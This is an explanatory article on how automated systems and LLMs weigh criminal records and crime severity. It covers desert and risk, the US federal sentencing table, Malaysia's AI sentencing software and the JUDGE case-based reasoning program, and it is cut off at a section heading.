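# Can machines weigh a criminal record or the severity of a past crime?

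## What it means to weigh a criminal record

Courts, landlords, employers and public agencies often look at people's criminal records when making decisions about them, and software now does part of this work. Some programs only retrieve the record. Others turn it into a score or a yes-or-no answer. These are automated decision systems, meaning software whose output either is a decision about a person or largely determines one. Whether such a system can treat a past crime as a moral consideration and give it the right importance is a question in machine ethics, the study and design of machines that take moral considerations into account when making decisions.

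Suppose a woman of thirty-four was convicted of burglary at twenty-two for breaking into a house while the owners were away and stealing some jewellery. She served her sentence and then kept within the law for twelve years. She now faces four decisions: a sentence for a new offence, an application for a flat, an application for a job, and an evaluation for a kidney transplant.

The sentencing judge has the best claim to consider the burglary. Courts commonly punish people with earlier convictions more heavily than first offenders, though lawyers and philosophers disagree about why they should. A landlord has no authority to punish her, but he may reasonably care whether she will pay the rent and leave the neighbours' belongings alone. The burglary is evidence about that, though twelve quiet years have made it weak evidence. For an employer, the relevance of the burglary depends largely on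 the job. An old burglary is some reason for care when a locksmith hires someone to open strangers' doors, and hardly any when a bakery hires a night baker.

The case for ignoring a criminal record is clearest in organ transplant evaluation. *Convicted Criminals and Transplant Evaluation* comes from the ethics committee of the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), an American organisation that oversees access to donated organs. It argues that a court sentences a person to a specific punishment, such as prison, a fine or probation, which does not include the loss of medical care. Even a prisoner should therefore be considered for a transplant, "absent any societal imperative", although consideration does not guarantee an organ.

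The judge, the landlord, the employer and the transplant team could agree on every fact about the burglary and still be right to weigh it differently. A designer who reuses a weight from one of these settings in another is therefore making a mistake, even if every database entry is correct.

### Conduct, severity, record and status

People mix up four things when they speak of a criminal past. The *conduct* is the woman's act of forcing a window and taking jewellery. Its *severity* depends on the harm done and on her culpability, meaning how far she was to blame. The *criminal record* consists of the official entries for arrests, charges and convictions. Her *status* is the category other people then put her in, that of "former offender".

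A person's criminal record often doesn't match what the person did. Many burglars never get caught, so their burglaries don't appear on any record. Other people have a record for something they didn't do, because the police arrested the wrong man or a screening company matched the wrong name. This is why the disposition matters, meaning whether a case ended in a conviction, ended in a dismissal, or is still pending. A dismissed charge may stay on the record for years, and it is poor evidence that the person did anything wrong.

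The record is also an unreliable guide to severity. The word "burglary" can cover both a teenager who took beer from a neighbour's garage and a man who entered an occupied bedroom with a knife. After a plea bargain, in which a defendant admits a lesser charge in return for a lighter sentence, the record can show an offence much less serious than what happened.

Status carries the least information. A yes/no field for "criminal record" omits the offence, its date and its disposition. Status can still matter in its own right. OPTN's *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy*, a white paper from the American transplant network, discusses incarceration status alongside such criteria as social support and adherence (whether a patient will keep to the treatment). A doctor might consider whether a prisoner can get to follow-up appointments, which is a separate question from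 what the prisoner did.

### Desert and risk

A past crime can be relevant to a decision because of desert, which is what the person deserves for what they did, or because of risk, which is the estimated probability that they will offend again.

The severity of a past crime matters mainly to how much punishment a person deserves, which depends directly on the harm and the blame. Severity helps predict a new offence only where people who committed grave crimes reoffend more often, and there is no general reason why they should. A man who killed his brother in a quarrel thirty years ago did something far worse than a man who has shoplifted every month since the spring, but the shoplifter is much more likely to offend again.

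Severity does come back into forward-looking decisions in one way, because it also matters how bad the feared offence would be. Someone who wants to limit harm should multiply:

expected harm = probability of a new offence × harm if it happens

A 30 per cent chance of a theft that does 2 units of harm gives an expected harm of 0.6. A 1 per cent chance of an assault that does 100 units gives 1, so the assault deserves more attention even though it is less likely. But these figures measure the harm of a possible future offence, and the past offence is used only to help predict it.

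Time also affects desert and risk differently. Twelve law-abiding years are good evidence that the woman's risk has fallen, but they do not change how bad the burglary was. One might still argue that a person who has changed deserves less blame now. The court has already imposed the punishment she deserved for the burglary, and she has finished serving it. A landlord who turns her away because burglary is a terrible crime is adding to that punishment.

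An estimate of risk is a prediction, and somebody still has to decide what to do about it. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that train on text and can answer questions and give reasons, differ in how well they separate predicting from deciding. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on 697 scenarios from fields that included hiring, housing and criminal justice. Each scenario described two people with identical qualifications and different demographic traits, such as race or gender. The researchers asked each model who was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should get it. They then compared how often the model treated the pair equally under each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated them equally much more often when deciding than when predicting, with an average gap of 0.55, where 0 means no difference. For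 GPT-5.5 the gap was slightly negative, at −0.14, and it was close to zero once the researchers dropped the instruction to pick one candidate. The scenarios varied demographics, not criminal records, so the results don't show how the same models would handle an old burglary.

### Five questions for any system

The distinctions so far suggest five questions to ask about any system that handles criminal records, whether a paper form or an LLM.

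1. Are the relevant facts represented?
2. Should they count in this decision?
3. How much should they count, and on whose authority?
4. Does their weight change with the other facts?
5. Can people explain the result, challenge it and revise it?

Designers often decide how to represent a criminal record when they choose the columns of a database, long before anyone mentions ethics. For a burglary, the minimum is the offence, the date and the disposition, but judging severity takes more, such as whether anyone was at home. An LLM can read a free-text description, so it isn't limited to fixed columns, but it has to work out which facts matter and notice when one is missing. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing tests of moral competence in LLMs and objected that the tests usually supply the morally relevant features and seldom check whether a model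 notices that a fact is missing. For example, the entry "arrested for burglary, 2014" omits how the case ended, which a careful caseworker would want to know first.

A morally relevant feature is a fact about a case that bears on what ought to be done. Many recorded facts are not relevant in this sense, and some irrelevant facts affect decisions anyway. When Bhargava and colleagues forced the six models to choose between identical candidates, all six favoured whichever candidate came first in the prompt, although a person's place in a list is no reason to give them a flat. A criminal record is a harder case because it is relevant to some decisions but not others, so we have to specify the decision when we ask whether machines can weigh one.

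**Weight and authority.** The weight of a feature is how much it counts for or against a decision, compared with the other features. A legislature, a landlord or a software company that the applicant has never heard of may set it. Where nobody has openly set it, the people who apply the criterion do so themselves. OPTN's ethics committee, in its slides on non-medical criteria for transplants, *Revision of General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* (2021), complained of a lack of clear standards and thresholds, and of criteria open to stereotyping and value judgements.

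The legal authority for a system's settings can also change while the system stays the same. American law has for decades prohibited employment practices that create unjustified barriers by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. A blanket ban on applicants with convictions can create such a barrier if convictions are more common in one group than in another. According to *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Husch Blackwell, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel challenged the constitutionality of the established reading of these rules on 9 June 2026. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency responsible for the rules and the source of that reading, rescinded guidance nearly forty years old on 30 June. If an employer had configured hiring software to fit the older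 reading, the software would run the same way in July as in May, but the legal basis for its settings would have become uncertain.

**Interaction.** Many scoring systems add up points. Suppose a tenant's score is 3 points for a burglary, minus 0.2 for each year without an offence. After twelve years the woman scores 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, and a neighbour with no conviction and the same twelve years scores −2.4. The gap is still 3 points, as it was on the day of the conviction, so the burglary counts as much as it did then. To make it count less over time, the designer has to let one fact change the weight of another, for example by multiplying the 3 points by 0.9 for every year without an offence, which leaves about 0.85 after twelve. A look-back period, the number of years for which a past offence still counts, is a cruder method. The offence might keep its full weight up to the seventh year and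 have none afterwards.

The conviction may even count in the woman's favour if a charity that helps people leaving prison is hiring a mentor. Philosophers who think that reasons in general can switch from counting against something to counting for it, depending on the context (a view called holism of reasons), often doubt that moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that anyone could write it down completely as rules or a formula.

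**Explanation and revision.** If a landlord refuses the woman because of the burglary, she needs to know that this was the reason. The explanation is of little use to her unless she can also show that the entry is wrong, belongs to someone else, or is too old to matter, and somebody has the power to change the decision. One place to do this is an individualised assessment, which reviews the particular person and circumstances instead of applying a rule to a whole category.

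### Machine ethics and its kinds of agent

In *How to build nice robots*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy from Lund University, Stenseke (2025) describes the central aim of machine ethics as creating artificial moral agents, or machines with capacities such as moral reasoning and ethical decision-making. The usual terms for discussing how much of such a capacity a machine needs come from the philosopher James Moor.

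Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* distinguishes four kinds of agent. An *ethical impact agent*, the weakest kind, is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to an appointment on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine that must hand out the right amount of money. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, the capacity to have thoughts about something), and the standard example is a normal adult human.

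A tenant filter that drops every conviction older than seven years is an implicit agent. Someone judged that old offences should stop counting and wrote that judgement into the code. An explicit agent would hold a more general principle, perhaps that an old offence counts for less unless it was serious, and would apply it to the facts about each applicant. The boundary between the two is not sharp. Moor (2007) allows in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of his argument, that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. A filter with enough exceptions for type of offence, disposition and age at the time begins to resemble a principle.

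Some critics think that machines rarely need ethics of their own. Stenseke discusses van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objection that a heart monitor works in a morally charged setting without being able to reflect on right and wrong, because it reports to doctors, who decide. Record-checking software could do the same up to a point, but whoever designs the report has to decide whether to include a dismissed charge or an offence from thirty years ago, which already requires judging what is relevant.

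Other writers deny that LLMs are moral agents. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can own its commitments and act on reasons, and that LLMs do neither. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also denies that they have moral competence in the strong sense, which includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. If this is right, a person or an institution has to answer for every refusal that an LLM helps to produce, but the LLM might still weigh a burglary well. Moor points out that a chess program plays well without consciousness, and thinks what matters is whether a machine gets the necessary information and processes it acceptably. He also distinguishes between whether a machine can make a decision competently and whether it should be allowed to make it. For example, a robot might be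 perfectly able to choose a woman's next meal, but she might justifiably prefer to choose it herself.

### Where the weights come from

A person chooses each weight in a hand-written rule, while a fitting procedure adjusts the weights in a statistical model until its output matches past outcomes as closely as possible. An LLM acquires its weights indirectly. Training on vast amounts of text, and usually on ratings of its answers, adjusts billions of internal numbers that together determine how much a burglary affects an answer.

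The meaning of a statistical model's weights depends on which outcomes its designers chose. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) uses a well-known dataset connected with COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool in American criminal justice. The data pair defendants' criminal histories with a label for whether each person reoffended within two years. Weights fitted to that label estimate risk. Further fitting can't make them measure desert, because the label doesn't record what anyone deserved. They also partly estimate the chance of getting caught, since unrecorded offences don't appear in the data.

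The source of the weight an LLM gives to a past crime is harder to trace. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that learning from large amounts of text can produce moral abstractions in a model without explicit moral teaching, and warns that mostly English training text can skew a model towards the values of Western, educated and rich societies. The weight may also vary between answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that an LLM can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. A landlord who describes the same burglary twice in different words might therefore get a cautious answer the first time and a forgiving one the second.

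## Sentences computed from severity and record

Federal judges in the United States begin every sentencing by calculating a range of months. They score the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, then look up the range in a printed table. This can be done by hand, but anyone who designs sentencing software has to decide how many months a past conviction should add to a sentence, and the table is a public answer to that question.

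### The federal sentencing table

The table has 43 rows, one for each offence level, and six columns, one for each criminal history category from I to VI. Each of the 258 boxes gives a range of months in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* reports that courts sentenced 61,678 people under the system in fiscal year 2024.

The weights come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, an agency within the judicial branch that Congress directed to write the guidelines. It has seven voting members and two non-voting ones, according to its *Introduction, Authority, and General Application Principles* (2025). The current manual dates from 1 November 2025. A revision will replace it on 1 November 2026 unless Congress objects, but the Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) does not change any number in the table.

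The offence level measures severity. Each crime has a base level, and the judge adds or subtracts levels for particular facts, such as a weapon, an injury or the defendant's role. Some base levels already depend on culpability. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), involuntary manslaughter starts at level 12 if the defendant was criminally negligent, at 18 if he was reckless, and at 22 if he was driving recklessly. The victim dies in all three cases, so the difference comes from how the defendant behaved.

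The criminal history category measures the record, and judges work it out by adding points for earlier sentences:

- 3 points for each prison sentence longer than thirteen months;
- 2 points for each other sentence of at least sixty days;
- 1 point for each remaining sentence, up to a total of 4 points.

Points for old sentences lapse. A sentence of more than thirteen months counts if the court imposed it within the fifteen years before the new offence began, or if the defendant was still in prison for it during those years. Shorter sentences count for ten years. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) puts people with 0 or 1 point in category I, 2 or 3 in category II, 4 to 6 in III, 7 to 9 in IV, 10 to 12 in V, and 13 or more in VI.

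The woman who committed a burglary at twenty-two is now thirty-four. If the court gave her six months in jail, the two points lapsed two years ago and she is in category I. If it gave her eighteen months, she still has three points and is in category II. The burglary could be the same in both cases, because the guidelines measure the severity of a past crime mostly by the length of the sentence. How much the burglary counts now therefore depends partly on how lenient or harsh the judge was twelve years ago.

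The Commission changed these rules in November 2023. Before then, a defendant who committed the new offence while on probation or parole got two extra points. The Commission's research found that these points added almost nothing to the prediction of rearrest. Such defendants now get one extra point, and only if they already have seven or more. The same amendments lowered the offence level by two for many defendants with no points, though not for those who used violence or had a gun.

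### A robbery, worked through

A man walks into a shop, pulls back his jacket to show a pistol, and leaves with $800. Nobody is hurt, and he later pleads guilty.

Robbery has a base level of 20. Brandishing a firearm, which includes showing part of it to frighten someone, adds 5, for a total of 25. A defendant who pleads guilty normally gets 2 levels off for accepting responsibility. He gets one more level off if he pleads early enough to save prosecutors from preparing for trial and they ask the court to grant it. With both reductions, his level is 22.

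His record determines the column. Suppose his earlier convictions were all for fraud and each brought a separate two-year prison sentence within the last fifteen years, so each is worth 3 points.

| Earlier two-year sentences | Points | Category | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | I | 41–51 |
| One | 3 | II | 46–57 |
| Two | 6 | III | 51–63 |
| Three | 9 | IV | 63–78 |
| Four | 12 | V | 77–96 |
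| Five | 15 | VI | 84–105 |

The five old frauds roughly double the sentence for the robbery. A first offender would have to commit a crime six or seven levels more serious, at level 28 (78–97 months) or level 29 (87–108 months), to face about the same range as the man in category VI. The pistol added only five levels, so in this case it counts for less than the frauds.

How much the record matters also depends on the offence level. At level 12, moving from category I to category VI triples the bottom of the range, from 10 months to 30. At level 32, the same move raises it from 121 months to 210, a much larger increase in months but less than double. At level 43, the sentence is life in every category, so the record makes no difference.

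The kind of past crime matters more directly under the career offender rule. If two of the man's earlier convictions had been for violent felonies or serious drug offences, he would go straight to category VI. His offence level for a robbery with a twenty-year maximum would also rise to 32, or 29 after the plea, making the range 151–188 months.

### What the table leaves to the judge

The judge decides whether the facts behind the score are true, for example whether the man showed the pistol on purpose. She also picks a sentence within the range. At the lower levels she may be able to choose something milder than prison, such as probation or home detention, but at level 22 every range requires imprisonment.

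The judge then decides whether the range is right for this defendant. Federal law requires a sentence that is "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for purposes that include just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public and rehabilitation. She must consider the defendant's history and character and the need to avoid unjustified differences between similar defendants. The manual used to list grounds for a "departure" from the range, including that the criminal history category overstated how bad a record was. The U.S. Sentencing Commission removed departures from the process in November 2025. Judges can still give less weight to a misleading record, but they now do so under the general statutory factors.

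Judges have been free to sentence outside the guideline range since *United States v. Booker* (2005). Based on the evidence the jury heard about Freddie Booker's drug dealing, his range was 210 to 262 months. The judge then found that he had dealt in another 566 grams of crack cocaine and had obstructed justice, which raised the range to 360 months to life, and sentenced him to 30 years. The guidelines were binding at the time, and the Supreme Court held that raising a binding range based on facts no jury had found violated the right to a jury trial. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range correctly and consider it, and appeal courts review the sentence for reasonableness.

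The Court made an exception for prior convictions. A judge may find that a defendant has one without asking a jury, on the theory that a court has already established it with full procedural safeguards. That is a good reason to trust the record, but it doesn't settle how much the conviction should count.

Prosecutors also affect the sentence, because the table doesn't limit which charges they bring. If they charge the robber separately with brandishing a gun during a violent crime, he faces at least seven years on top of his other sentence. The five levels for the gun then come off, which leaves level 17 after the plea. A first offender would get 108–114 months (24–30 for the robbery plus 84 for the gun) instead of 41–51 for the same crime.

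### Should earlier convictions raise a sentence at all?

The robber has already served his time for the frauds. If a court adds forty months to his robbery sentence because of the frauds, it seems to be punishing him for them again. Theorists of punishment have argued about this for decades, and those who think a sentence should match what the offender deserves have three main answers.

George Fletcher and Richard Singer argued that a criminal record should not increase a sentence. A sentence should match the crime before the court, and the shopkeeper suffers the same fright whether or not the robber once committed fraud. The state has already sentenced the robber for each fraud, and he has served those sentences. This view is simple and avoids double punishment, but applied strictly it leaves no room for the leniency that most people think a first lapse deserves.

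Andrew von Hirsch and Martin Wasik took account of a criminal record through a discount for first offenders. They argued that people are fallible and that a decent person can give way to temptation once. The court should therefore punish a first offence less severely and give the offender a chance to take its criticism seriously. Each new conviction makes it harder to believe that the crime was out of character, so the discount shrinks. After a few convictions it is gone, and the offender gets the full sentence for the crime, but never more.

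Others think that repetition makes a person more culpable. Julian Roberts compared it to premeditation, because someone who has heard a court condemn his conduct is especially aware of what he is doing when he repeats it. Youngjae Lee argued that a conviction gives a person a duty to organise his life so that he doesn't reoffend, for example by avoiding certain company or getting treatment for an addiction. For Lee, the repeat offender's extra wrong is his failure to do this.

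The trouble with both arguments is that many repeat offenders have less control over their lives than first offenders do. A man who steals to pay for heroin may know that theft is wrong and still find it harder to stop than he did ten years ago. Punishment can also make reoffending more likely, since people lose jobs and homes because of a conviction, and without them find it harder to avoid crime. There is also no obvious point at which sentences should stop increasing. Without a cap, a tenth shoplifting offence could bring a longer sentence than a robbery.

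The three answers would give a programmer three different formulas. Here is how they might look for a crime whose full sentence is 60 months, with invented figures:

| Earlier convictions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No increase | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Discount gradually lost | 42 | 48 | 54 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Greater culpability | 60 | 66 | 72 | 78 | 84 | 90 |

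The federal table is closest to the last row. For the robber with the fraud convictions, the bottom of the range rises by 5, 5, 12, 14 and then 7 months with each successive prior sentence. The third and fourth prior sentences add the most, whereas under a fading discount most of the rise would come early and then stop. The table does cap the increase, but only at 13 points.

Risk is another reason to count a record, since a longer sentence keeps likely reoffenders away from the public. Some American courts look at a separate risk score for this purpose. If risk were the only reason for the history categories, though, the table should include age, because the Commission's research has found that people reoffend much less as they get older. Instead, a man of sixty with 13 points is in the same column as a man of twenty-five with the same total.

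The manual describes people with a record as more culpable than first offenders, and it also cites research on who reoffends. Having two justifications makes the weights hard to criticise. A defender can answer the objection that category VI is harsher than people deserve by saying that it protects the public, and can return to desert if the predictions turn out to be poor. Each reason may justify some increase, but the Commission has never said how many of the robber's extra 43 months each is meant to justify.

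### The software in Sabah and Sarawak

In February 2020 the magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, became the first in Malaysia to sentence people with the help of AI. Sarawak Information Systems, a state-owned company in neighbouring Sarawak, had developed the software with the judiciary. The company, not a commission, set the software's weights, estimating them from sentences that courts in Sabah and Sarawak had handed down between 2014 and 2019.

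The software covered only two offences at first, drug possession and rape. David Wong, then the Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, wanted sentences to be consistent. He told SoyaCincau (2020), a Malaysian technology site, that people everywhere complain when one offender gets a year in prison and another only a fine. The software would also save magistrates from looking up old cases while they listened to submissions.

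The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, described the first hearing. Christopher Divingson Moinol, aged 26 and unemployed, pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for a good behaviour bond, citing the tiny amount and crowded prisons. The prosecutor wanted a prison sentence as a deterrent because the offence was rampant in Sabah. After hearing both sides, the magistrate opened the program and typed in the weight of the drug, whether the defendant had a previous conviction, and his occupation, marital status and age. A large screen showed the recommendation of nine months in prison, with an estimated probability of 52.56 per cent. She asked whether he still wished to plead guilty, and he did. She invited both sides to respond, but they stood by what they had already said, and she sentenced him to nine months.

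In her other case that day, the magistrate gave Denis Modili, who had 0.01 grams of the same drug, twelve months instead of the ten the program recommended, according to Gempak, a Malaysian entertainment site that relayed a *New Straits Times* report. *Malaysia* (2026), by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, says she wanted to deter other offenders. The High Court later reduced the sentence without giving a reason. The institute, which tracks the use of AI in criminal justice around the world, describes two further cases.

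| Case | Offence | Recommendation | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divingson Moinol, 2020 | 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months |
| Modili, 2020 | 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months, reduced on appeal |
| Kheung Peng Yin, 2021 | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800–1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 |
| Sukerdi bin Damit, 2025 | 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months, upheld on appeal |

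In the two cases from 2020, the man with sixteen times as much of the drug got the lower recommendation. The criminal record may explain this. Modili was already serving eight months for another drug offence, and if the magistrate entered that as a previous conviction, it could easily have outweighed a difference of 0.15 grams. But the weights are not public, so neither Modili nor anyone else outside the project can check whether or how much his other case raised the recommendation. With the federal table, anyone can work out that the robber's frauds added 43 months to the bottom of his range.

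The record also seems to enter the program in a very crude form. The magistrate typed in *whether* Divingson Moinol had a previous conviction, which suggests a yes-or-no field with no room for the offence or its date. Liew's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing with the help of AI*, an interview with Wong's successor Abang Iskandar, lists "past acquittals" among the inputs. This is probably a slip for convictions, since other accounts mention a conviction or a prior criminal record. If the program did use acquittals, that would be a serious fault, because a court that acquits someone has declined to find that he did anything wrong.

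The software spread to the rest of the country in 2021. According to *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia*, a trial of the software began in the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia on 23 July, with thirty more offences added in August and a further stage planned for early 2022. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that the recommendations there still drew on cases from Sabah and Sarawak. A magistrate in Kuala Lumpur was therefore getting advice based on sentences from courts in Borneo, and local problems such as the "rampant" drug use that the prosecutor mentioned may well have influenced those sentences.

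### What the defence lawyers objected to

Ismail objected in court that the program might affect the magistrate's thinking. She replied that it would only help her decide. He also argued that its use violated the constitution. The Star's *Coded justice* (2020) reported this claim on the day of the first hearing. Reuters' *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reports his further objection that Malaysia's Criminal Procedure Code makes no provision for AI in the courts. The constitution allows the state to take away a person's liberty only "in accordance with law", so an unauthorised influence on a prison sentence is at least arguably a problem. The judiciary has answered that the recommendation doesn't bind anyone and that the sentence remains the magistrate's own.

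That answer depends on magistrates being willing to disagree with the recommendation. Ismail told Reuters that "the AI acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates might accept its advice without question. Judging by the available figures, they often didn't. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, analysed cases from the pilot and found that judges had followed the recommendation in a third of them. Some gave lower sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave higher ones because they thought the suggested sentence would not be a deterrent.

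The figure shows that judges did not follow the software blindly, but it may still have influenced them. A magistrate who sees a recommendation of ten months and decides on twelve has departed from it, but she might have chosen six if she had never seen it. To measure this influence, researchers would need to compare similar cases decided with and without the software, and the Khazanah figure comes from cases where the judges had it.

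Ismail also complained that AI can't weigh mitigating factors. The problem is partly that the system lacked the necessary inputs. His client's lawyer could argue that prison would do more harm than good, but the system had no field for that argument, so the magistrate who heard it got the same nine-month recommendation she would have got without it. Abang Iskandar conceded to Liew that the parameters may leave out what is unique to a case, and gave this as a reason judges can ignore the recommendation. More fields, or a system that reads free text, would reduce this problem. The human rights lawyer Charles Hector Fernandez told Reuters that some kinds of mitigation need a human mind, but whether they do is a larger philosophical question.

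The Bar Council made the more practical complaint that lawyers had received no guidelines and had no chance to comment when the courts in Kuala Lumpur began to use the software for twenty types of crime. Lawyers will find it hard to argue against a recommendation if they don't know what produced it.

### Why a fitted model can't justify its own weights

The company has not published its method. In *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, a commentary on the Modili case, Khong and Ho (2022) suggest that the software may use two standard techniques, linear and logistic regression. Linear regression estimates a quantity, such as the length of a sentence in months, while logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome, such as prison instead of a fine.

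The simplest case shows where such weights come from. Suppose that 100 past offenders with no previous conviction got eight months on average, and 100 with a previous conviction got eleven. A linear regression on these cases, fitted by minimising the squared errors, gives:

predicted months = 8 + 3 × (1 if there is a previous conviction, otherwise 0)

The 3 is the average extra time that past magistrates gave. The formula would be the same whether or not they had a good reason for it.

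Suppose the same magistrates also gave unemployed people two months longer than employed people with the same drugs and the same record. If employment is one of the inputs, the model will add two months for being unemployed. This will make it more accurate, because accuracy here means agreement with what the magistrates did. A programmer who removed the two months for the sake of fairness would lower the accuracy score. So the score that developers use to check whether the model works doesn't measure whether unemployed people deserve longer sentences.

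Sarawak Information Systems removed one variable, race, so the program cannot use it directly. But occupation and nationality remained, and if either differs between ethnic groups, the model can reproduce part of any past bias through them. The Khazanah researchers called measures such as removing race valuable but imperfect, and also thought five years of cases was a limited basis for the weights.

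The US Congress told the Sentencing Commission to keep its guidelines neutral as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status. It also said that a defendant's employment record and family ties are generally inappropriate reasons to recommend prison. A Malaysian magistrate, by contrast, types in the defendant's occupation and marital status. Some judges think a steady job and a family are good reasons for leniency, and they may be right. But someone should have to defend that view openly, and when a regression computes the sentence, the view can affect the result without anyone having defended it.

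If 52.56 per cent was the estimated chance that a court would send a defendant like Divingson Moinol to prison, the chance of a milder sentence was nearly half. The program recommended prison because it was slightly more likely. If every court followed that rule, all such defendants would go to prison, when previously about 47 in 100 would not have. Sentencing would become harsher, even though every number in the software came from past practice. If developers then retrained the program on the new sentences, its estimated chance of prison would rise to almost 100 per cent.

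There is still a reasonable case for learning from past sentences. If one magistrate gives six months and another twelve for identical facts, the sentence depends on who hears the case. Giving every such defendant the average of nine months removes that difference and draws on the experience of many judges instead of one. Comparing past sentences also reveals that judges disagree. But the average can't establish that nine months is the right sentence. If most magistrates were too harsh on small-scale drug users, the average will be too harsh as well, and applying it will extend that harshness to every such defendant.

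The U.S. Sentencing Commission faced the same problem. When it wrote the first guidelines in the 1980s, it began with data on past practice, including 10,000 detailed case reports, so its table is partly a record of what judges used to do. The difference is that the Commission could decide that past practice was wrong. It raised sentences for many white-collar offences because it thought courts had been too soft on them. It still revises its rules in public and gives reasons. In the 2026 amendments, it reviewed all 298 facts that can adjust the level of particular offences and deleted 26 that no court had applied in five years. One of them was an increase for aircraft hijackings in which someone died. A death is obviously relevant to severity, but such cases had hardly ever come up.

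The confusion over desert and risk suggests that some of the Commission's weights are wrong, but a defendant's lawyer can read them, find the stated reasons, and argue that those reasons are bad. Developers could make a fitted model almost as open by publishing its weights and asking a court or legislature to approve each input. Judges who prefer to reason from particular earlier cases instead of averages need a different kind of program, one that can show which cases it relied on.

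### What courts and legislatures now allow

South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a roadmap for judicial AI in December 2025 that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. In *Governing adjudication with AI*, Sungsoo Choi and Oh (2026) reviewed Korean research on predicting court decisions and found that lawyers and engineers had worked almost entirely separately. No study was co-written by an engineer and a jurist, and none of the legal work evaluated a Korean model.

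They want the two groups to build constitutional principles into the design from the start, including the principle that punishment must follow culpability. They also argue that a dataset should separate predictions of guilt, the applicable provision, and the sentence. This matters particularly for criminal records, because an earlier burglary may be a proper reason for a longer sentence but a poor reason to conclude that someone committed this burglary. A model that predicts the sentence directly from the case file could use the earlier burglary for both purposes.

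Choi and Oh recommend simple, interpretable models before any deployment, with tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Such a tool could have estimated how many months Modili's other drug case added, but a judge would still have had to decide whether it should have added any.

In India, the Kerala High Court told its district courts in July 2025 not to use AI tools to reach findings or decide orders and judgements. The European Union permits AI in court under conditions. Its AI Act classes systems that help judges interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk, which would include sentencing software like Malaysia's. Providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. According to the act's preamble, the final decision must remain with a human. The providers' duties were due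 to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Malaysia still has no rules on AI in criminal proceedings. A general AI bill with testing and human oversight for high-risk systems should reach parliament early in 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). Chief Justice Wan Ahmad Farid has promised a practice direction on AI for lawyers and court officers. Judges have a separate guide. He encourages the use of AI to save time but says that it must never replace judicial discretion, according to Malaysiakini's Chinese-language report of his speech, *司法机关将发AI新实务指示，规范律师法庭官员使用* (2026). As an example, he cited the abolition of the mandatory death penalty in 2023, which let judges consider the circumstances of defendants whom they previously had to sentence to death.

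## Reasoning from earlier cases: the JUDGE program and its successors

The software in Sabah and Sarawak reduced five years of sentences to a set of weights. A judge can instead work from a single earlier case. In a stabbing case, for example, she remembers an earlier stabbing, considers whether the new one is worse, and adjusts the sentence up or down. Computer scientists call this case-based reasoning. It suits sentencing because the judge can point to the earlier case and explain how the new one differs.

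Bain (1986), in *A Case-Based Reasoning System for Subjective Assessment*, described JUDGE, a program that sets sentences by reasoning from earlier cases. He built it at Yale University to model how judges think, not for use in courts.

### One judge, two answers

Bain prepared by talking to judges in Connecticut's Superior Court. He described to one of them the case of a sixteen-year-old babysitter with no record who had molested two children. The judge first said he would strongly oppose treating the boy as a youthful offender, a status that would have brought a milder sentence. He changed his mind in the same answer, because the boy had no record and the children had not suffered severe trauma. The judge suggested a suspended sentence of three years with psychiatric treatment, or a suspended sentence with five years' probation if the boy counted as an adult.

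Six weeks later Bain raised the case again. It sounded familiar to the judge, but he couldn't remember what he had said. This time the judge insisted that the boy was an adult, and he wanted to give him at least five years' probation. He had first given the boy the benefit of the doubt because of his clean record, but now he did so only because of his age. The only explanation he gave for the change was that he had presided over an agonising juvenile case in the meantime.

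Bain concluded that the importance a judge gives to a feature depends on the judge's experience of similar cases, though one judge is weak evidence for this. Still, the interviews point to a problem with copying judges. A program that learns from experience as this judge did will also let one unusual case change the next defendant's sentence.

### How JUDGE reached a sentence

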